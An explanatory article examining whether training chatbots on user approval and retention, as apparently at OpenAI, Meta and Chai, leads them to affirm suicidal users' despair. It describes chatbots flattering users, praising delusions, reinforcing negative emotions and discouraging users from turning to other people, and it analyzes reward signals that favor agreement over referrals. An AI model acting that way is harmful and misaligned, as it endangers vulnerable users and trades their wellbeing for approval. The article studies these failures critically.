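# Engagement-optimized training and chatbot validation of users' suicidal thinking

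## How training on user reactions could make a chatbot affirm despair

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Meta AI run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting what is likely to come next. Many people talk to them about how they feel, and some of those conversations turn to suicidal ideation, or thoughts of suicide. Passive ideation means wishing to be dead, active ideation means thinking of killing oneself, and intent goes beyond both. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives ChatGPT's weekly users as 800 million, so 0.15 percent would be about 1.2 million people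 a week.

What these people get back varies. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used a chatbot for emotional support. Nearly nine in ten had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis help. That is a form of referral, a reply that urges the user to contact a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person. But 54 percent reported at least one harmful behavior: the chatbot had normalized or encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking with other people, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. (The 54 percent lumps together rather different things, so it gives no rate for chatbots affirming suicidal despair in particular.)

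One explanation for chatbot replies that affirm despair is that developers tune chatbots partly on what users like. Users like agreement, so the models become sycophantic, meaning they tend to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or the users' interests. OpenAI drew a similar connection after it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. A competing explanation is that users steer the chatbot into such replies, a claim at issue in Raine v. OpenAI, a wrongful-death suit by a teenager's parents. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of where developers use users' reactions in building a chatbot.

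### From raw text to a released chatbot

A developer first pretrains a model on an enormous amount of human writing, adjusting it until it predicts the next word well. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in the same manner, whether consoling or cruel, and has no consistent way of responding to people.

The next step is fine-tuning on example replies. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains the base model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and others by existing models.

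In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, the developer's software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. These scores are called reward signals. OpenAI uses several at once, covering whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. The company gives each signal a weight, and the combination of signals and weights shapes how the finished model behaves.

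Nobody can score every reply by hand, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would judge a reply. Paid raters traditionally supply the training data by comparing pairs of replies. If the data comes instead from users' reactions, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the reward model's score is a user feedback signal.

In the spring of 2025, before releasing a new model, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff chat with the model, and checked its answers in high-stakes situations, including those involving suicide. It then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares their reactions. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns before deciding whether to launch.

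Users' reactions can therefore change the model during reinforcement learning and later, in the A/B test, influence which finished model the public gets.

### What "engagement optimization" covers

Engagement optimization means training a model, or choosing between versions of it, to raise user approval, conversation length or retention (the share of users who come back within a set period, such as a week). Critics of chatbots often use the phrase loosely for practices that work by different mechanisms and can occur separately.

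The most direct practice is to use ratings as a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emoji that users can attach to Meta AI's replies. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one, then trained three versions of a chatbot with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. In a live A/B test, the version with a weight of 0.1 drew 9.7 percent more hearts than the version with 0, and the version with 0.3 drew 28 percent more. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Helpfulness scores fell by 4 percent at 0.1 and 16 percent at 0.3, and safety scores slipped too. The heart-predicting model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores, because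 users seldom react warmly to them. Meta relied on the separate safety reward to limit this.

None of this shows a chatbot affirming hopelessness, and some of it suggests the opposite. In one sample from Han and colleagues, a user says the day is going badly, and the reply that scored higher for predicted hearts added sources of support. The heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to close conversations early, since people often leave a heart as a goodbye.

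A company can also select for retention without training on user ratings, by building several versions of a chatbot, testing them on the public and keeping the one people return to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) confirms that the company tracks whether users come back, because it considers return a sign that the product is useful, and says that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks. But someone who comes back because yesterday's advice worked counts the same as someone in a state of emotional reliance, meaning dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company to the detriment of other relationships or obligations. Retention is also better suited to choosing between versions than to rewarding individual replies in training. Han and colleagues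 found that a 10-point rise in the share of first-day replies with a heart was associated with 8 percent higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, but they warn that retention is hard to predict from particular replies.

The term "engagement-optimized" also covers product features that build rapport, such as a memory of past chats, a warm persona and follow-up questions. These can shift a model toward agreement even without user ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the model's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content, and fine-tuned five models on the result. The warm models made more factual errors than the originals, by about 7 percentage points on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed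 sadness. Two models fine-tuned on the same conversations in a cold style showed no such general decline, so fine-tuning alone is unlikely to explain the errors. However, the test questions had checkable answers, and a statement such as "my life will never improve" can't be checked in the same way.

The evidence on memory is more mixed. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 students, then asked several models for personal advice with and without a memory profile of each student. The profile increased overly agreeable answers by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent in GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. In *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, chatbots also used more deferential and agreeable wording when memory was on, for users of quite different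 backgrounds.

Varadarajan and colleagues found that respondents who encountered more prompts to keep talking also reported somewhat more reliance on the chatbot. Meta's models trained on users' heart reactions asked fewer follow-up questions, so a developer that adds such prompts to build rapport may be working against its own approval signal.

### Acknowledging pain and validating despair

Agreeing with a suicidal person can be appropriate. *The who and what of validation* defines validation in therapy as telling people that their responses make sense in their situation. *Psychotherapy with Suicidal Patients* describes it as part of the foundation of treatment, because it eases aloneness and self-blame and suggests that someone can understand and help. In *Exploring Counselor Practices and Risk Assessment in a Proactive Digital Intervention*, a study of counselors who messaged young people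 on Instagram, counselors validated what had led a young person to feel suicidal "without validating the act of suicide itself".

Validating despair means endorsing the user's conclusion that life is hopeless or that death is reasonable, which is different from acknowledging that the pain is real. Suppose a user writes that they are worn out and nothing will ever change. A chatbot might reply, "You've carried this for a long time, and of course you're exhausted. Who could you tell tonight?" Or it might reply, "Of course you're exhausted, and you're right, it won't change. Other people wouldn't understand." Both replies are gentle, but the second agrees that nothing will change and discourages the user from turning to other people.

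People rating chatbot replies can miss the difference between comfort and agreement. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) split supportive replies into soothing (comfort), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's account of causes or blame). They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts with no persona, as a close friend and as a therapist. Compared with the default, both personas soothed more, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. How much a reply soothed barely predicted how much it endorsed. By majority vote, lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both marked, and they found the friend and therapist about equally helpful.

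The posts were ordinary venting and requests for advice, the lay raters were judging replies to other people's troubles, and even the trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement. Within those limits, the result suggests that ratings like these would do little to stop a model from drifting into endorsement, but would not push it there either, because the raters showed no clear preference for the replies that endorsed more.

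### A worked example with two reward signals

The effect of the weights is easiest to see in numbers. These are illustrative and come from no real system. Reply A is warm and urges the user to tell someone. It scores 0.8 on the main reward, which stands for accuracy, helpfulness and safety together, and 0.4 on user approval. Reply B affirms the user's hopelessness and scores 0.3 on the main reward and 0.9 on approval. Let w be the weight on the main reward and 1 − w the weight on approval. Then:

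- A scores 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.4w
- B scores 0.3w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.6w

The two replies score equally when the main reward's weight, w, is 0.5. At w = 0.7 reply A scores higher, 0.68 to 0.48, and at w = 0.4 reply B does, 0.66 to 0.56. Adding an approval signal, or increasing its weight, until the main reward carries less than half the weight is therefore enough to favor affirming despair, even if nobody at the company decides that doing so is good.

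The example assumes that users like B more than A, and the tipping point depends on how much more. If A scored 0.7 on approval instead of 0.4, B would win only if w were below about 0.29. If users liked A at least as much as B, B would not win at any positive weight on the main reward.

When B earns the higher reward, training makes the model more likely to write it, but not certain to. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized form of reinforcement learning in which training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Here r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly training favors higher-reward replies. If the model writes B 5 percent of the time before training and A the rest, and w = 0.4, B's reward is 0.1 higher than A's. B's share then rises to about 12.5 percent at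 β = 10 and about 51 percent at β = 30. With w = 0.7, training at β = 10 cuts B's share to under 1 percent. If the model never writes B before training, B's probability stays at zero.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and had publicly available reward models score 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Preference training can thus push a model toward agreement or away from it, depending on what the raters preferred. The researchers conjecture, but did not test, that the preference for agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as a user with a thumbs-up button does.

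Real training pipelines are also more complicated than a weighted sum over two replies. Meta, for example, applied its heart, helpfulness and safety rewards to different sets of prompts, so the rewards seldom conflicted over the same reply the way they do for A and B here.

### The causal chain

Four things have to be true for training on user reactions to explain harm to a suicidal person, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

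Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give reasons to expect users to reward validation. People like responses that support their views, they rate a reply before its consequences arrive, they cannot see everything the chatbot does, and a few deliberately reward bad behavior. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, however, respondents rejected sycophancy more firmly than any of the other fourteen chatbot behaviors listed, and they ranked honesty about uncertainty first among seven desired qualities and emotional warmth last. But what people endorse in a questionnaire may differ from what they reward while using a chatbot. More worryingly, the survey also asked respondents to rank six possible replies to a suicidal disclosure, three that offered crisis resources or a human and three that kept the conversation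 going. Those without recent suicidal ideation clearly favored resources and human help (a score of +1.30, where zero means no preference), while those with two or more risk markers scored +0.07. Ratings from the users who most need a referral may therefore do the least to encourage chatbots to offer one.

**Training or selection passes the preference on to the model.** Showing this requires comparing models that differ only in the user signal. Meta's three versions come close, and they mostly learned cheerfulness from users, along with a habit of saying goodbye.

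A general rise in flattery would not necessarily affect conversations about suicide, because developers train separately on safety. A model might praise a bad business plan and still handle a suicidal message well. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the habits do spill over, because models learn to confuse empathic support with endorsement if raters reward affirmation. Their argument is about incentives, and they illustrate it with press reports of delusional users.

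A chatbot's reply, good or bad, may not affect what the user does. In the survey, people who had seen chatbots suggest professional help were no more likely to have contacted a professional than those who hadn't. But people who had seen a chatbot suggest turning to a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of having contacted someone they trusted. This is a correlation based on what people remembered. If it reflects a real effect, a chatbot that talks a user out of confiding in family does harm that including a hotline number would not undo.

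### Rival explanations, and what each predicts

If engagement optimization is the cause, a chatbot trained or selected on user reactions should affirm despair more often than an otherwise identical chatbot that was not, when the same user brings the same troubles to both. Giving user approval more weight should also make this more frequent. The other explanations lead to different predictions.

User steering means that the user's own framing, persistence or pretexts move the conversation toward harmful replies. If steering were the whole explanation, the two chatbots would do about equally badly with this user and equally well with a user who does not push. Jain and colleagues suggest a reasonable version of this idea, that sycophancy may depend on the interaction instead of being a fixed property of a model. But in their data, the same students' histories affected Gemini 2.5 Pro a great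 deal and had no detectable effect on GPT 5.1. If user pressure works on one model and fails on another, the developer either built in that susceptibility or left it in. Checking this requires a multi-turn safety test, which scores a whole conversation and not only the first reply, because steering usually takes more than one message.

Distressed people may also be the ones who seek out chatbots. Among the respondents of Varadarajan and colleagues, 62 percent turned to a chatbot partly because they did not want to burden or worry anyone. The MIT Media Lab's summary of its research with OpenAI links extended daily use to worse outcomes, but describes this as a correlation, not a causal finding. If the distress came first, the user would fare about as badly with either chatbot. This responds to the claim about harm, but it doesn't explain why a chatbot would tell such a person that things are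 hopeless, and the two chatbots could still differ in that respect.

In the survey, 44 percent of people without active suicidal thoughts reported harmful chatbot behavior, compared with 67 percent of those with such thoughts and 90 percent of the 21 people with a recent psychiatric hospital stay. The share did not rise with how often people used the chatbot. This pattern fits both selection and steering. Sicker users may draw out worse replies, ask riskier questions, or remember the exchanges differently.

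A model may also learn to agree from human text, before any training on user reactions. Friends commiserate, as do strangers on forums, and a model trained on their writing will do the same. If this were the only cause, both chatbots would affirm despair, and so would the base model they came from. The mathematics of Shapira and colleagues suggests that this explanation complements the one from user reactions more than it competes with it, since pretraining supplies the 5 percent and reward determines whether it grows. Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar at a later stage of training, where imitating warm examples was enough to raise models' agreement with false beliefs.

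Safeguards may also fail for reasons unrelated to approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI acknowledged its guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations. If this degradation is the cause, both chatbots should handle an early disclosure properly and get worse as the conversation grows. Their failures should include missing obvious warning signs as well as affirming the user's despair.

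No company has published this ideal comparison for suicidal users. Publicly available chatbots differ in their pretraining text, safety training and memory features as well as in their use of ratings. If two of them respond differently to the same user, that is evidence against the idea that the user's steering alone explains the responses, but it doesn't show that training on user approval caused the difference.

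## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released a noticeably more agreeable version of ChatGPT, withdrew it within days and published two explanations of what had gone wrong. Companies seldom describe how users' ratings affected a particular model, so the episode is some of the best public evidence on whether approval signals can change a chatbot in public use. But the episode was an accident, so it wasn't designed to separate one cause from another or to show how the model treated suicidal users.

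### Rollout and rollback

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had revised its personality several times since launching it in May 2024. OpenAI began releasing the new version on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* listed better handling of memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to make the model more proactive in guiding conversations, but did not mention users' ratings.

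Complaints began almost at once. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a user whom ChatGPT advised to put $30,000 into a business idea that was obviously a joke, and another, pretending to have paranoid delusions, whom it praised for clarity and self-trust. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) reports that on the Friday, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with someone on X who had called the model "very yes-man like lately". By Sunday he had written, in a post that Fortune quoted, that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic.

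Late that Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to match the user's tone and "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid flattery. An OpenAI employee at first blamed the original prompt for the problem. Willison later added a correction, writing that OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe was not the cause and that the new prompt was a stopgap. The training is therefore the more likely cause.

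The full rollback began on Monday, April 28, and took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, Altman announced that all free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would follow, as Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reported. OpenAI published a short explanation the same day and a much longer one on Friday, May 2.

The timing counts against user steering as the cause of this change, because hundreds of millions of people would not all have started seeking praise on the same day. Some of the screenshots came from people trying to provoke the model, so they are a poor guide to how often it behaved this way. But OpenAI monitored usage and feedback from the whole rollout for two days and also concluded that the model's behavior had changed for the worse.

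### OpenAI's account of the causes

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, the OpenAI team responsible for the chatbot's tone, gave a similar explanation on Reddit. According to VentureBeat, she said that excessive praise can emerge when a team gives too much weight to signals such as thumbs-up clicks.

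In its May 2 explanation, OpenAI said that its engineers build an update by testing many small adjustments to training separately and then combining them into one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have played a part in "tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

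One of the update's changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company also said that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift.

This account is arithmetically plausible. In the earlier example with two reward signals, the reply that affirmed hopelessness scored higher once the main reward carried less than half the weight. Lowering that weight from 0.7 to 0.55 would leave the better reply ahead. A second reduction of the same size would lower it to 0.4, and the worse reply would then score higher, even though testing either change alone would have revealed no problem.

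If the primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check, something else must already have favored agreement, whether another reward or a habit that the model picked up from human text. OpenAI did not name this influence. Paid raters' preferences are one candidate, since Shapira and colleagues found that publicly available reward models often score agreement with a false belief above a correction. The thumbs signal may therefore have strengthened a tendency that GPT-4o already had.

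OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. That fits the mixed results Jain and colleagues later got with memory profiles.

Many later accounts blame the update's sycophancy on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback signal alone. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment on how sycophantic chatbots mislead novices, summarizes OpenAI's post as attributing the problem to this new signal. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) gives a similar summary. But OpenAI's post introduced the signal with the words "for example".

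Some reporting supports the simpler version, however. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote in The New York Times in November 2025 that OpenAI's teams met on the Monday of the rollback, examined the update, and concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. If the teams concluded this before May 2, the explanation OpenAI published was more hedged than the one its staff had already reached. Further checks may have made the cause less clear, or the company may have preferred to spread the blame over several changes. Training the same model again without the thumbs signal and comparing the two would show whether the simpler version is right, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

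It is also unclear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using it as a reward signal for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. But in its April 29 explanation, OpenAI described this feedback as a regular part of how it teaches models to apply its principles. In August 2024, OpenAI had also announced a GPT-4o update that, according to its experiments and users' comments, people "tend to prefer", though it admitted that it could not say exactly how the replies differed. The reward signal may have been new in April 2025, but OpenAI had been consulting users' preferences about GPT-4o for at least eight months.

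### Why the review let it through

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behavior, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

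None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, a model's tendency to reflect the user's manner, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned malicious users seeking help to do harm. Such tests will usually miss a model that harms well-meaning users by agreeing with them.

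The gap is odd because the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for model behavior, already had a section against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed this out to Goldman (2025) in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. He found it worrying that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

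The A/B test was a poor substitute because OpenAI had trained the model partly on whether users liked its replies, and the test in effect measured the same thing. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in both training and the test. A good result therefore gave OpenAI very little evidence about whether the training signal had gone wrong. The testers' vague unease was the only check that did not depend on users' approval.

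Yet once everyone had the update, OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. They may have had different tastes from the people in the test. Jang said that some users appreciated the outgoing personality, while others found it cringeworthy. Users may also have enjoyed the compliments at first and become irritated as they were repeated, which would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback. In either case, the complaints were also user feedback, and they led OpenAI to withdraw the model within days.

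That correction worked because the flattery was absurd. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was so bad at being a sycophant. A user may post a screenshot when the chatbot extravagantly praises a silly business plan, but a user in despair who hears that their despair is reasonable has less reason to notice an error and probably less energy to complain.

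### HH, GG and the return rate

OpenAI's two explanations leave out much of how the company chose this version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. They report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, and that the company A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety with some users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

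OpenAI released HH despite objections from its Model Behavior team. A member of the team told the reporters that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

This is hard to reconcile with the explanation of May 2, in which OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be literally true if the testers raised the matter on Slack but not in their formal reports, and OpenAI did acknowledge that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The employees' version makes the launch look more like a decision to accept a known problem than an oversight. That matters more for judging the company's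 conduct than for the causal question, because the model behaved the same way whether or not anyone had written a warning.

The employees' more important addition is that one of the measures on which HH won was whether users came back each day. In the May 2 post, OpenAI mentioned "usage patterns" among the things it looks at in an A/B test, but explained the launch only by saying that users had liked the model. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, and that some colleagues had found this controversial. They were used to judging their work by how impressive the research was.

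Within days of the rollback, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of "optimizing for engagement", as quoted by Semafor. OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that return visits show ChatGPT is useful.

That answer is reasonable but incomplete. HH was supposed to be better at science and coding as well as friendlier, so people may have returned for help with their homework. Users' preference for HH also does not show that they preferred validation, because they were choosing between whole models. To learn which quality brought them back, OpenAI would need to break down the return rate, for instance by comparing people who used ChatGPT for code with people who confided in it.

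Concern about heavy use appears to have had limited influence inside OpenAI that spring. In March 2025, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT published research linking heavy use of ChatGPT to worse outcomes. The safety researchers considered nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. Doubts about the study may have been fair, since it showed only a correlation. But OpenAI launched HH based on a small A/B test, which suggests that it applied a lower standard to evidence in favor of a popular model than to evidence against heavy use.

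### Choosing a version is different from training one

HH's success in getting users to return daily does not show that OpenAI trained the model for that purpose. During training, a reward signal applied to an enormous number of replies can make a once-rare kind of reply common. Choosing between finished versions does not change how any of them reply, so it can select a highly validating model only if training has already produced one.

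The number of versions matters as well. Shapira and colleagues describe the choice of the best of several replies as a form of optimization whose pressure grows with the number of candidates, and the same reasoning applies roughly to a choice among models. Suppose that five versions reach the A/B test and that their return rates follow a bell curve. On average the winner will be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. If return rate and validation have a correlation of 0.5 across versions, the winner will be only about 0.6 standard deviations more validating than a typical candidate. With fifty versions, the second figure would be about 1.1. (These numbers are illustrative, and OpenAI has published neither the scores nor the correlation.)

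Choosing once among a handful of candidates therefore has a fairly weak effect, but the effect could add up over several updates if each winner is the starting point for the next. GPT-4o had been through several updates by April 2025, and the notes on the August 2024 update show that users' preferences had played a part in at least one of them.

The thumbs signal in training and the return rate in selection probably both contributed to HH, but the public evidence does not show how much each contributed. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reporters say whether the versions that lost to HH were also trained with the thumbs signal. If some were not, OpenAI may hold data close to the comparison that outsiders would need. State officials are now asking for such records. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed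 OpenAI in June 2026 for documents on, among other things, its engagement and retention strategies and its models' sycophancy.

### The version that came back

OpenAI told users that the rollback had restored a version with "more balanced" behavior. That version, known internally as GG, had come out on March 27, according to OpenAI's release notes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to revert to an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

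But on April 27 Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, and the one before HH was GG. Two days earlier, he had agreed with a post on X that said the model had been a yes-man "lately", even though HH had finished rolling out only that day. Both remarks are informal and neither is a measurement, but they suggest that Altman regarded GG as sycophantic too.

This weakens the case that the thumbs signal was the sole cause. By OpenAI's account, the signal was new in the April update, so it can't explain what was already wrong in March unless GG's training used something similar. Altman and other leaders also received the first strange emails in March, from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG was available for only the last few days of that month, so some of those emails may concern an even earlier version. Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents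 later sued OpenAI, had also begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, weeks before HH was released.

HH was in general use for less than a week, so connecting OpenAI's use of approval signals with harm to users over that spring and summer requires evidence about GG and the versions before it. OpenAI has explained the training of those models in far less detail. Soon after the rollback, Adler asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* whether withdrawing one update had solved the problem, and what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

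### From flattery to despair

Most of the public mockery was about the model's praise of users. On May 2, OpenAI said the update had also led the model to validate doubts, fuel anger, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. It named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior among its safety concerns. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that the company had not made this use a primary focus.

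Reinforcing negative emotions is close to validating despair but not the same, since a chatbot can make someone angrier at a landlord without agreeing that life is hopeless. OpenAI gave no examples of this reinforcement and no figures for how often it happened, in conversations about suicide or any others.

OpenAI was poorly placed to count mental health crises among its users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. Because the reporters went looking for these cases among hundreds of millions of users, the cases cannot show whether crises became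 more frequent under HH or GG than under earlier models.

OpenAI tested models' answers to questions about suicide before launch, and HH was among the candidates that had scored best on safety. Separate safety training may have kept the flattery out of HH's replies about suicide, in which case the causal argument fails for suicidal users. Or the tests may have covered users who asked about suicide outright but missed those who became hopeless over a long conversation without ever mentioning suicide. OpenAI has published neither the test questions nor HH's scores. The second explanation seems at least as likely, given that the same review process missed a personality change that ordinary users noticed within a day.

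The update is good evidence for one step of the causal argument. OpenAI, which had a reputation to protect, said that a signal based on users' approval had probably helped push a widely used model toward validating them, and that the model had validated negative emotions too. This gives reason for concern that the tendency carried over into replies to suicidal people, but it provides no data on whether it did.

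### Changes to launch review

On April 29 OpenAI promised to refine its training and system prompts to reduce sycophancy, to let more users test models before release, and to revise its use of feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also promised more personalization, including a choice of default personalities.

OpenAI's promise about long-term satisfaction would address flattery that users like at first but later find annoying. It might not help someone who is growing dependent on a chatbot for company, because they could report being satisfied for months. Personalization has a similar weakness, because if users can choose how agreeable their chatbot is, those who want agreement will get more of it. It also becomes harder to distinguish what the developer built from what the user asked for.

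On May 2, OpenAI made more specific commitments. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even on the basis of testers' impressions and even when A/B results looked good. It would also give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions. Under these rules, the Model Behavior team's objection could have stopped HH. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, sometimes run an optional "alpha" phase for users who wanted to give early feedback, and announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

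The new tests may miss subtler cases. For example, a model could score well on a test built around silly business ideas and still agree with a user's quiet, reasonable-sounding statement that nothing will improve. Adler warned in an interview with Goldman that training a model against sycophancy may only teach it to avoid obvious sycophancy. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought a full solution would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

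One early sign of how OpenAI behaved afterwards came on June 6, 2025, when it announced that it was withdrawing a new version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. This time the company acted on its own monitoring without waiting for a public outcry, but users had again received the model before anyone noticed the problem.

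## Chai's chatbots, trained to keep users talking

OpenAI compared return rates to choose between finished versions of GPT-4o, but Chai Research, a small company whose app offers chats with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, optimized each reply for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a system that estimated which of several possible replies was most likely to keep the user engaged and sent that one. In late March 2023, the month the paper appeared, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a Chai character called Eliza. There is good evidence of Chai's objective and some evidence of what Eliza wrote, but very little evidence connecting the two.

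### From user behavior to a choice of reply

Chai's chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, fine-tuned on novels and other literature. Irvine and colleagues had found that ordinary dialogue data made the replies bland.

Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers based their labels on what users did. In the main scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user then sent at least K more messages. K = 2 worked better than K = 1, and higher values brought no further gain. Another scheme counted a reply as a failure if the user pressed the button to request a different one. The researchers also tried star ratings, which the app requested for 5 percent of replies.

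They then trained a reward model, a version of the older and much smaller language model GPT-2, on millions of these labeled replies. It used the recent conversation to estimate how likely a reply was to count as engaging. For each user message, GPT-J produced four candidate replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

This selection left GPT-J itself unchanged, so it could favor only replies that GPT-J already wrote. Suppose that 5 percent of GPT-J's candidates affirm the user's hopelessness. If the reward model always ranked such replies first, the user would receive one 18.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). If it always ranked them last, the user would almost never see one. Over ten replies, the first kind of reward model would raise the chance of at least one such reply from 40 percent to 87 percent. (The 5 percent is invented, and the calculation treats replies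 as independent. In a real conversation, one bleak reply probably makes the next more likely.)

The labels give some reason to expect fewer referrals to outside help. If a chatbot urges a user to phone a sister, and the user closes the app to call her, the continuation label marks the reply as a failure. If a user dislikes seeing a helpline number and regenerates the reply, that also counts against the reply. Meta's heart reactions had the opposite bias, because users often sent them as a goodbye.

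But training that penalizes referrals does not necessarily reward validating a user's despair, because a chatbot can also keep someone talking by disagreeing, asking a question or changing the subject. Irvine and colleagues did not analyze the content of the winning replies, about suicide or anything else.

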